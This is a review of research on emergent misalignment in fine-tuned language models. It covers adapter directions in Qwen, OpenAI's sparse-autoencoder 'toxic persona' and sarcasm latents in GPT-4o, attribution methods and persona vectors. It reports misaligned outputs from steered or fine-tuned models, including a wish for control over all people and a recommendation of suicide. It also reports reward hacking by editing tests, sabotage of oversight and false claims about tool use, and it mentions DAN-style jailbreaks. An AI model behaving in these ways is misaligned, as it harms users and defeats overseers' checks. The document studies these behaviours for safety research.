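When thousands of pairs are spread over 48 layers, the later adapters respond to the earlier ones' changes, so their contributions are hard to separate. A researcher with only one pair to study can record a·x at every token and see which words activate the adapter. If the adapted matrix writes to the residual stream, b is also a candidate for a misalignment direction. The adapter then amounts to steering, h + αv, where v is b and the input sets the strength α.

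The adapter's effect is limited to the single direction b only at the layer where it acts. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn a change along b into changes along several other directions. The direction that best separates misaligned replies from ordinary ones in those layers may therefore differ from b.

Two vectors are also easy to follow during training. Turner's group reported that the adapter's vector turned sharply at one point, when the model's behaviour suddenly changed from aligned to misaligned. Rao and colleagues explain that the turn is measured as the cosine of the angle between two differences: the vector five steps earlier minus the current vector, and the vector five steps later minus the current vector. A vector that moves in a straight line gives −1, one that turns at a right angle gives 0, and one that doubles back gives +1.

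In their own runs they saw a spike around step 200 of the first round of training, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. Later rounds, which alternated good and bad advice, produced many peaks and troughs whether misalignment was rising or falling. The comparison is imperfect because the misalignment curve they cite comes from rank-32 runs. Still, the turning point doesn't yet look like a dependable warning sign. Betley and colleagues saw a more gradual change when they trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure and secure code. The two versions diverged after about 40 steps, and the probability of misaligned choices then rose steadily in the one trained on insecure code.

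### One direction in several fine-tunes

For the second paper, Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo's team used the direction to steer the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. The team also ablated it from the rank-1 fine-tune and from two other fine-tunes of the same model. Syed adds that these two had different training configurations and that removing the direction suppressed their misaligned behaviour too.

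Prompting could have shown that the three fine-tunes give similar bad answers, but not whether they produce them through a similar mechanism. The ablations are evidence that they do, because the other fine-tunes depended on a direction that was not fitted to them. Betley and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests.

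Later work on the same released datasets and models mostly supports the convergence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how activations had shifted in the group's three published 14B organisms, one for each kind of advice. The organisms scored 0.90 on an index of how closely the shifts share a direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same size.

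Nadaf also looked for the structure in the parent alone. He ran the parent on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, and extracted a few directions from the differences in activations. Adding these directions to the parent raised its misalignment rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from a fine-tuned organism as it generated answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval, 17% to 52%). The parent thus contains directions that can produce the behaviour before any harmful fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned organism may also produce it in other ways.

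In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the siblings also share components. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the three advice sets and examined its attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that fetch information from other tokens. They copied the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the parent and measured how far this moved the parent's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the parent's while the fine-tune wrote its answers. The table gives the share of misaligned replies.

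| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports but smaller for medicine, where replacing random heads produces about a third of it. Each figure comes from only nine prompts with 16 replies each, except the random-head rates, which are averaged over ten different sets of heads.

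In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers used one harmful domain to identify a small set of weights, which they deleted before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on that domain or a different one then caused much less emergent misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. This suggests that the different datasets rely on some of the same weights, and that those weights are largely separate from the ones used for the trained task.

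In a 2026 sequel, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues proposed a reason for the convergence. As Drake and Eberstadt summarise the argument, becoming harmful in general gives a lower loss (a better fit to the training data) than becoming harmful on one topic alone. Training on any of the datasets would then tend to push a model the same way.

### What siblings inherit from their parent

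A direction shared by fine-tunes of one model is much weaker evidence than a direction shared by unrelated models. The fine-tunes start from identical weights, and a small adapter leaves most of the original model's organisation in place. If the original model already has a direction for reckless or malicious speakers, every fine-tune inherits it in the same position, and any training that makes such speech more likely can strengthen it. Agreement among three fine-tunes may therefore reflect a single fact about Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rather than three independent findings.

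Separately trained models have no such common layout. If one model represented recklessness along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), copying the first vector into the second model would add a mixture of recklessness and something unrelated. The vectors often have different numbers of entries, too. The residual stream has 3,584 entries in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 5,120 in both the 14-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models, though the entries in those two larger models need not correspond.

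Besides sharing a base model, the fine-tuned models were all trained on harmful advice written by language models, and Haseeb and Tahir used the same random seed for all three of their runs. They caution that their directions may partly encode the content or style of the answers, and that results from models with a shared base do not show that the same heads would matter in other architectures or with other seeds. A fine-tuned model's activations can also carry clear traces of its training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the researchers added one such trace to a model trained on risky financial advice, and it answered a request for a joke by talking about high-growth stocks.

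Nadaf's comparison with random adapters does not settle this, because random adapters have learned nothing. Several models fine-tuned on harmless advice would be a better control, since they might also share a direction. One could be trained on the good medical answers and another on the safe financial answers that Rao and colleagues generated.

Syed tested whether unrelated models represent misalignment in the same way by translating directions from one model's activations into another's, using four small models from different families. The translated directions suppressed the unwanted behaviour about as well as random ones did, so the test did not show a shared representation.

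## OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4o with sparse autoencoders, June to December 2025

In June 2025, the same month the Qwen papers appeared, OpenAI used a different method on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and looked for latents that became more active after fine-tuning had made it misbehave. They could read the texts that activate each latent, so they could also try to name what had changed. The direction that Soligo's team found in Qwen was a difference between two averages and came without any description of what else it might represent. OpenAI published two follow-ups in December 2025, and Wang and colleagues presented the original work at the ICLR conference in 2026.

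The team wanted to know which concept inside the model connects training data about insecure code or car repairs with malice in general.

### Training on wrong answers

GPT-4o wrote most of the training data. OpenAI had it produce 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science) and write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. For example, when a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin before going in. Adding secure and insecure code brought the total to 26 datasets. OpenAI fine-tuned all of GPT-4o's weights, so the result doesn't depend on a small adapter.

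The test had 44 open-ended questions, and the grader was stricter than the one in the original insecure-code study. It counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so expressing a wish for more power didn't count. When a reply was garbled, absurd or off topic, the team sampled another. All the datasets of wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. The insecure-code model's misalignment score was about 20%, while models trained on wrong answers about health, cars, science and mathematics scored between 56% and 71%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the advice and to the code model's tendency to reply in code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned. Among versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of pre-training, the effect generally grew with size once the models were large enough to stay coherent.

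A model instructed to give wrong answers wrote the fine-tuning data, and the student model may have copied traces of that model's character from thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning mostly prevents this, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a number for each. The team used it to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or cars. Misalignment appeared again in most of these runs. The health run collapsed and never earned much reward. The others became less coherent as they became more misaligned, so the team reported the last checkpoint at which no more than 5% of replies were garbled or off topic.

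Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it before the harmful training. This agrees with Nadaf's later finding that the Qwen model contains directions that can produce the behaviour even before such training.

OpenAI also ran both kinds of training on "helpful-only" models, internal versions trained to answer requests without the usual safety refusals. After fine-tuning, the helpful-only GPT-4o was about as misaligned as the ordinary one. After reinforcement learning, the helpful-only o3-mini was considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version, although both had scored 0% for misalignment beforehand. The team hypothesizes that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own samples than when it imitates samples from another source.

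Even before the harmful training, 7% of the helpful-only GPT-4o's replies were misaligned. In about half of those replies, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked how to handle a problem in their life. OpenAI had not known about this behaviour, and an ordinary set of prompts was enough to reveal it.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The autoencoder takes the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer as input. OpenAI trained it on the base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet to chat, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training documents. At each token, it keeps the 64 most active of its 2.1 million latents and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the sum of coefficients as standard autoencoders do.

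The team trained the sparse autoencoder on the base model because it guessed that the concepts behind the surprising generalisation form during pre-training. It then applied the same autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. This works only if fine-tuning leaves the model's representations mostly unchanged, which is plausible here because 6,000 examples in batches of 64 make only about 94 training steps.

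The team began the search by running the 44 test questions through the original model and a fine-tuned one. For each latent, it averaged the activity over all tokens except the system message, then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. It did this for nine misaligned models, the eight trained on obviously wrong advice and the one trained on insecure code. It then averaged the nine increases for each latent and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest average increase. The team kept the top 1,000 for the next stage.

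A latent's activation can rise because the latent causes the misbehaviour or because the model's answers have changed in style. To distinguish these cases, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates separately, adding the latent's direction to the residual stream at every token, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer. The team kept the 40 latents that produced the most misaligned replies.

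Latents differ in how strongly they need to be steered, and strong enough steering with any latent makes a model incoherent. So for each of the 40 latents, the team tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent. Ten latents remained. When the team steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction under the same 10% limit, these ten latents reduced misalignment.

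None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 made the final ten, and the runner-up in the steering test ranked #89. The latents that changed most were therefore not the ones with the most control over the behaviour, and an investigator who relied on the ranking alone would have studied the wrong ones.

### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

The latent with the strongest effect, #10, raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent for several reasons. In pre-training documents, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a wartime transcript in which German airmen joke about shooting at crowds, and a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction. The logit lens links the latent's direction to words such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When the team steered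 GPT-4o with the latent and offered the model one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people.

Most of this evidence would also fit a latent for nasty speech in general. The argument for a *persona* depends on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without limits, while others disguise the request, for instance as historical research. The team compared the latent's peak activity on thousands of prompts of each kind. Peak activity distinguished the character-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second figure matters more because both groups of jailbreaks contain requests the model should refuse.

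The next three latents all concern sarcasm. Latent #89 activates on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, #31 on satire in reported speech and #55 on the sarcastic remarks of fictional characters. Their directions overlap only partly, with cosines between 0.19 and 0.33. Much of the confidently bad advice on the internet is presumably a joke, so a model that has to predict bad advice could do it by imitating someone being sarcastic as well as someone malicious.

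To see what each latent does, the team used a wider set of prompts that tested for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, for steered GPT-4o and two of the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Overall misalignment | Illegal suggestions | Factual errors | Absurd answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steered with #10, toxic persona | 57 | 54 | 0 | 1 |
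| Steered with #89, sarcastic advice | 43 | 76 | 0 | 18 |
| Steered with #31, sarcasm and satire | 38 | 43 | 22 | 39 |
| Steered with #55, sarcasm in fiction | 23 | 78 | 18 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned on obviously wrong health advice | 60 | 96 | 84 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

Steering with the toxic persona latent (#10) brings the overall score close to the health model's but produces no factual errors, while the health model makes them on 84% of the prompts for that category. None of the ten latents reproduces the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The paper's title, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, therefore somewhat overstates the effect of #10 alone. Subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned models also suggests this, since according to OpenAI it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad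 legal advice. OpenAI also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes replies incoherent or causes them to break off abruptly.

Which latents were active varied with the training data in a way that makes some sense. Training on obviously wrong advice raised latents #31 and #55, and those models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice raised #249, a latent for understatement. Wang and colleagues treat this as suggestive, and say that explaining how the latents work together may require tracing the model's circuits.

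### Why bad advice would raise a villain latent

In an experiment that bears on the cause, the team steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the training answers. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good ones. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to lower the loss, so training on bad advice directly favors activating this latent, even if nothing else in the model changes. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to tell someone to ignore a flickering dashboard light. The same latent is associated with threats and crime, so the model takes on those too.

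This explains why acting like a villain lowers the model's loss, but learning to be wrong only about cars could lower it too. Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn general harmfulness because it fits such data better. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers another explanation, based on superposition. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and strengthening one feature can also strengthen nearby ones. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss models, the study found that features from harmful training data lie closer to features for harmful behaviour than features from harmless data do. Removing the training examples nearest to the toxic features cut misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing examples that a language model judged to be bad.

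Some evidence for personas comes from models' outputs rather than their latents. o3-mini's chains of thought, which OpenAI can read in full, mention characters such as "AntiGPT" and "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak) more often after training that rewards wrong answers, though still in fewer than a tenth of cases. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests a different persona theory using only questionnaires. GPT-4o and three other models answer questions about moral values while playing various characters, and the paper measures how much the answers vary between characters and within each one. Its hypothesis is that training on insecure code damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. This differs from the theory that a particular bad character becomes stronger, and reading a single latent would not settle which theory is right.

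### Latent #10 as an early warning

Among the models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers, the increase in latent #10's activity separated the aligned from the misaligned without error. For the most relevant latents, activity on one test question was usually enough to classify a model accurately. This is impressive, but the task was an easy one, because the team had picked the latent using nine of the same misaligned models and already knew from the ordinary test which models were misaligned. The result doesn't show whether the latent can detect misalignment that the test misses, which is what would make it useful as a detector.

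In one experiment, the team mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared on the 44 questions when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The activation of latent #10 had already risen substantially when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%.

"Early" is slightly misleading here, because each mixture produced a separate, fully trained model, and the model with 5% bad code did not later become misaligned. The experiment shows that the latent is more sensitive to bad data than the broad misalignment test is. A test of whether the model writes vulnerable code was also more sensitive, since its score rose above baseline at a smaller share of bad code than the broad misalignment score did. An auditor who suspected the code could have run that test through a chat window.

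Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4o models trained on diluted insecure code could pass the standard questions almost perfectly and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the training data. If OpenAI's 5% models behaved the same way, the latent's early rise signalled a real fault that the 44 questions could not elicit. If not, it was a false alarm about behaviour, though still a useful sign of contaminated data.

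The team also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed tests by editing them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. However, latent #10 was more active in it than in a control model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

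Here too, the problem showed up on other prompts. The cheating model acted as if it had used tools it lacked in 17.8% of test cases, compared with 6.6% for the control. It sabotaged oversight, for example by removing a safety check to make a program faster, in 45.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the control. The latent did not indicate which test to run. When the team steered GPT-4o with #10, sabotage increased but false claims about tools did not. Those claims did increase with a separate "deception" latent, which the team found by repeating the search on the cheating model. An o3-mini model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also became more deceptive while scoring 0% on the main test, but the team measured latents only in GPT-4o.

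In another case, the misalignment score rose while the latent's activation hardly changed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers, including correct ones, sometimes produced replies that the grader marked as misaligned. These models were also unusually incoherent, and when the team excluded the incoherent ones, less than 1% misalignment remained. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which garbled replies occasionally come out malicious. If they are right, the higher score was an artefact, and the latent's activation was correctly unaffected by it. Still, one model suggested that a user urinate on their own lawn every morning to keep a neighbour off it, and an operator who relied only on #10 would have had no warning about that model.

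### Re-alignment with a few correct answers

The team could reverse the misalignment without any knowledge of the latents. They continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, in batches of four. Its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 4.1% after 10 steps, 0.8% after 20 and 0.1% after 30, which is 120 examples. The score was still 0.1% at step 35 because of one ambiguous reply. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, with a score of 0.5% at step 35.

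The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the other repaired model. Its latent #10 activation fell but did not return to the original level, which was some evidence of an incomplete repair that was barely visible in the headline score. On a wider set of tests, all forms of misbehaviour declined, but some remained above normal after 180 steps.

Anyone with fine-tuning access could have discovered this remedy and measured its effect on behaviour, but the analysis of latents helps explain why so few examples are enough. If training has mainly changed which existing character the model plays, a little more training can change it back, whereas newly learned harmful knowledge would presumably take longer to remove.

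### Attribution, December 2025

Two members of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, criticised their earlier search in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). That search ranks latents by how much they changed, so it can discard an important cause that changed only a little. It also needs a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison. Their replacement needs only the misaligned model and estimates each latent's contribution to a particular bad reply.

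Let *a* be the activation at one token of the prompt, *d* a latent's direction (with length 1) and *ā* the average activation over many prompts. Let *L* be the log-loss of a reply, the negative logarithm of its probability, so that a less likely reply has a higher loss. If the latent helped to cause the reply, resetting it to its average value should make the reply less likely. The quantity of interest is therefore

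ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(unchanged)

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. For a small enough change, however, the change in a function is roughly its slope times the change in its input. The slope of *L* along *d* is g·d, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and the input changes by ā·d − a·d. This gives

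ΔL ≈ (g·d)(ā·d − a·d) = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

One backward pass through the network gives *g* at every token, and each latent then needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a latent has a·d = 3 on some prompt and an average of 1, and the slope for a harmful reply is −0.5. Its attribution is −(−0.5) × 2 = 1, so resetting the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the reply about 2.7 times less likely. A latent scores highly only if it is more active than usual and that activity makes the reply more likely.

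This score is also high for latents that help with any fluent reply, such as those for grammar. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore subtract the attribution for a harmless reply to the same prompt. If the slope for the harmless reply is +0.1, its attribution is −0.2 and the difference is 1.2. The prompt's activations are the same for both replies, so only the slopes differ. They average the differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of replies. The estimate is poor where the slope changes a lot between the two values, so they still check the highest-scoring latents by steering.

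OpenAI's researchers first tried the method on a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies. The logit lens linked the top latents to words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". The 100 latents with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest changes in activation, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also did better in the second test, which used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

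The same latent had the largest effect of any latent on either list in both tests. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it activates on long, heated political arguments and its logit-lens words include "unacceptable", "screaming" and "revolt". A tester with only chat access would have had little reason to look for a link between flattering a user and threatening humanity. Steering shows only that this latent *can* produce both behaviours. This result also makes it less clear that the toxic persona is the main control, because the latent that looks most important may depend on how the researchers choose the candidates.

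Attribution doesn't require a clean comparison model, but researchers still need to know which fault they are looking for, because they must first collect bad replies and pair them with good ones.

### The assistant persona

The original search looked at latents whose activation rose. In December, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several could re-align the misaligned models when OpenAI added them back. Most of the ten strongest concern explanations, advice or answers in question-and-answer text, though one activates on death notices and other sad news.

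Latent #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, had the largest effect. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, whereas every other latent that re-aligned the models made their replies less coherent. It activates on instructional, explanatory prose in web pages. In chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active latent. Steering with it made answers clear, neutral and practical, and steering against it made them abstract and whimsical.

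Adding the toxic or sarcastic latents to a normal model makes it misaligned, and subtracting them from a misaligned model helps to repair it. Adding back the assistant-type latents also repairs a misaligned model, but subtracting them from a normal one often does little harm. OpenAI infers that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment and that the assistant-type latents protect against it. It speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

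This adds a second route to the same behaviour, which may help explain why subtracting latent #10 did not fully repair every model. The figure of less than 1% is for the broad misalignment score, though, which doesn't measure whether a model still gives the wrong advice it learned. A fair black-box comparison would be a system prompt that reminds the model to act as a careful assistant. If that worked equally well, the latent would still be a good explanation but would not be needed for the repair.

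### What only OpenAI had

OpenAI published its training data, test questions and grading instructions, so outsiders could repeat much of the behavioural work for as long as they could fine-tune GPT-4o. They could not check the claims about GPT-4o's latents, because several things they needed were available only inside the company.

| Ingredient | What OpenAI used it for |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's weights and activations | Measuring latents, steering and attribution |
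| The base model and its pre-training documents | Training the autoencoder |
| Smaller models from the GPT-4o family | Testing the effect of size |
| Helpful-only versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini | Testing the effect of safety training |
| An o3-mini model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks | Studying reward hacking |

Other researchers could only look for similar features in open-weight models, and some soon did.

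Wang and colleagues say, reasonably, that the autoencoder led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods of finding directions would have. At about the same time, Soligo's team found a direction that controls misalignment in Qwen using only a difference of means, so finding such a direction does not require an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. The autoencoder's contribution was to split the change in the model into parts that people could try to name, including the sarcasm latents, which a single averaged direction would have blended with everything else.

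The paper also describes this case as a fairly easy audit. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the dictionary learned before it still fitted the fine-tuned model, and misalignment was likely to be among the most prominent changes. A company's normal post-training is longer and teaches many things at once, which would make such a change harder to distinguish from the others and might require different tools.

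Wang and colleagues' main reservation is that they already knew what they were looking for. Betley's team had discovered the behaviour, supplied questions that elicited it and shown that a language model could grade it. OpenAI used that knowledge to rank the latents and to judge the effects of steering. To see how much depended on it, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test questions. Out of 2.1 million latents, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone could have found them by reading the documents that activate each of the top 100, but would still have had to decide which of the 100 mattered. The team also did not know how to test a latent's effect on a misbehaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

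## The search for persona features in open-weight models, 2025

In May 2025, the month before Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were using sparse autoencoders to look for persona features in two small open-weight chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's. Their post, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), presents the results as a partial replication. They also released the autoencoders, so anyone can look up a latent and check what it does.

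### From a shift in activations to a list of latents

Each autoencoder has 131,072 latents, of which an average of 64 are active per token. Arditi and Chen trained them on 500 million activations, about 70% from pre-training text and 30% from chats, plus roughly 0.5% from insecure code and bad medical advice. They included chats because they suspected that emergent misalignment involves the model's assistant persona, which ordinary web pages would rarely activate.

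They then fine-tuned each model on the bad medical advice and ran the medical questions through it and the original. At the last token before the reply, they averaged the activations of each version and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a difference of means, δ, which they compared with each latent's direction d:

cos(δ, d) = δ·d / (|δ| |d|)

If the original model averaged (1, 1) and the fine-tuned one (2, 3), the shift would be (1, 2). A latent along (0, 1) would score 0.89, and one along (1, 0) would score 0.45. For each layer, Arditi and Chen kept the 200 latents with the highest scores.

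To see which of these latents affect behaviour, Arditi and Chen wrote 32 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to return a lost wallet containing $500. They steered the original model with each latent and measured how much the probability of the misaligned option changed. The test takes little compute because the model produces only one letter, but they acknowledge that a latent that merely favours the letter A can also score well. The strongest effects were around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen, so they concentrated on layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Claude described the 200 latents in each of these layers and rated their relevance to misalignment. Arditi and Chen then picked ten per model by hand.

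| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 2.1 million latents | 131,072 latents |
| Autoencoder's training data | 136 billion tokens of pre-training text | 500 million tokens, mostly pre-training text and chats |
| Model it was trained on | Base model | Chat model |
| Ranking of latents | Rise in average activity across all tokens except the system message | Match with the shift at the last prompt token |
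| Final selection | Steering, with a limit on incoherence | Human judgement, aided by Claude's labels and steering scores |

An autoencoder's training data may matter as much as its size. Arditi and Chen trained three more autoencoders on Llama's layer 11, each with different data. The one trained only on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer relevant latents than those whose data included chats, a result they call preliminary. OpenAI's autoencoder was also trained only on pre-training text but still yielded persona latents, perhaps because it was 16 times larger and trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

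### Villains, sarcasm and manipulation

One Llama latent, number 87027, activates on "DAN" jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play an evil character. When Arditi and Chen steered Llama with this latent and offered it one wish, the model responded with a request that the user hack a government facility and cause a nuclear meltdown. Another latent, 16205, activates on descriptions of gaslighting and abusive relationships. When they steered Llama with this latent, it responded that as ruler of the world it would isolate disobedient people and tell them it was their fault.

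Of the ten latents chosen in Qwen, the two best matches concern sarcasm. Others activate on cruelty and on fictional villains such as Sauron. One activates on code-injection attacks, although the fine-tuning data was all medical.

These themes are much the same as in GPT-4o, but not every selected latent looks like a character. Llama's latent 33274 activates on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks and also on antonyms and opposites. Another, 110281, activates on requests for nonsense, and steering with it produced a plan to make money quickly by folding a paper clip 17 times to open a "temporal rift".

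The ten Llama latents score between 0.079 and 0.134, well above the cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4096) that two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically have. Each latent still accounts for only a small part of the shift. The square of a cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along a direction, which is under 2% for the best match. If the ten directions were at right angles to one another, they would together account for about 11%.

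Arditi and Chen first reported results from a single fine-tuning run per model. After a commenter asked about this, they trained each model with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared for all three seeds, including all ten that had been selected. In Qwen, 158 of the top 200 did, including five of the selected ten. Nine of Qwen's selected ten appeared for at least two seeds. The lists are therefore fairly stable for this dataset, but Arditi and Chen did not repeat the search with other kinds of bad advice, as OpenAI had.

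### Ablating ten latents, and the good-advice control

The team then removed the ten selected latents from each fine-tuned model, at one layer only, and sampled 64 answers to each of the eight standard questions. Misalignment fell considerably but did not disappear, and the replies remained coherent. Arditi and Chen do not describe removing ten random latents for comparison, a control that mattered in Haseeb and Tahir's work on attention heads.

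As another control, they fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, which also strengthened many of the same latents. The size of the increase in Llama surprised them, although bad advice still strengthened the latents more. They suggest, with very little confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these latents and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. In the comments, a co-author of the original insecure-code study offered the related explanation that narrow fine-tuning makes a model less capable in general, including at behaving as an assistant should.

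An auditor who found a stronger villain latent in a customer's fine-tuned model would need to compare that model with one trained on harmless data about the same subject before concluding that the customer's data was harmful. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made this comparison part of their search for persona features. They subtracted each latent's average activity in a model fine-tuned on good answers from its average in a model fine-tuned on bad ones, so that changes common to both cancel out. They used Arditi and Chen's autoencoders for Llama and Qwen, and Google's for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

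Jailbreak, sarcasm and manipulation latents still rose. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidates across the four models, mostly by their descriptions, and 25 of them produced coherent misalignment when used to steer the well-behaved models. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that steering with a single latent produced while no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.

| Model | Strongest latent | Misalignment rate |
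|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five effective Qwen latents. Some overlap was likely, because both teams searched the same dictionaries for descriptions of jailbreaks and manipulation. The steering results are harder to attribute to the choice of labels. Random latents from the same top 200 almost never caused coherent misalignment, and their best rates averaged 0.2% or less in the three models tested. The selected latents averaged between 2.2% and 4.6% in those models, so most of them also had little effect.

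Vetter and colleagues also found that refusal and assistant-identity latents weakened after harmful training, much as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o. Strengthening one such latent in the medical Llama model cut its misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona to a single direction and reports that some ordinary conversations can move a model away from it.

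### Persona vectors

In July 2025, Chen, Arditi and three colleagues published *Persona Vectors*, which extracts a direction for a trait from a model's answers to contrasting prompts, without an autoencoder. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

The researcher first chooses a trait, such as evil, and writes system prompts that encourage or discourage it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives examples of such pairs, in which one prompt tells the model to harm and manipulate people and the other asks for kindness and helpfulness. The model answers a set of questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards those that fail. The persona vector is then

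v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

where each h̄ is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers. This is another difference of means, but unlike the Qwen direction found by Soligo's team, it requires no misaligned fine-tune. Researchers can therefore compute it before any harmful training takes place.

Drake and Eberstadt describe two uses for these vectors in fine-tuning. A developer can screen training examples by how strongly they project onto the vector, or add the evil vector to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. They also built an evil vector by this procedure and used it to make Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but it overlapped only modestly with the misalignment direction they used in the rest of their work.

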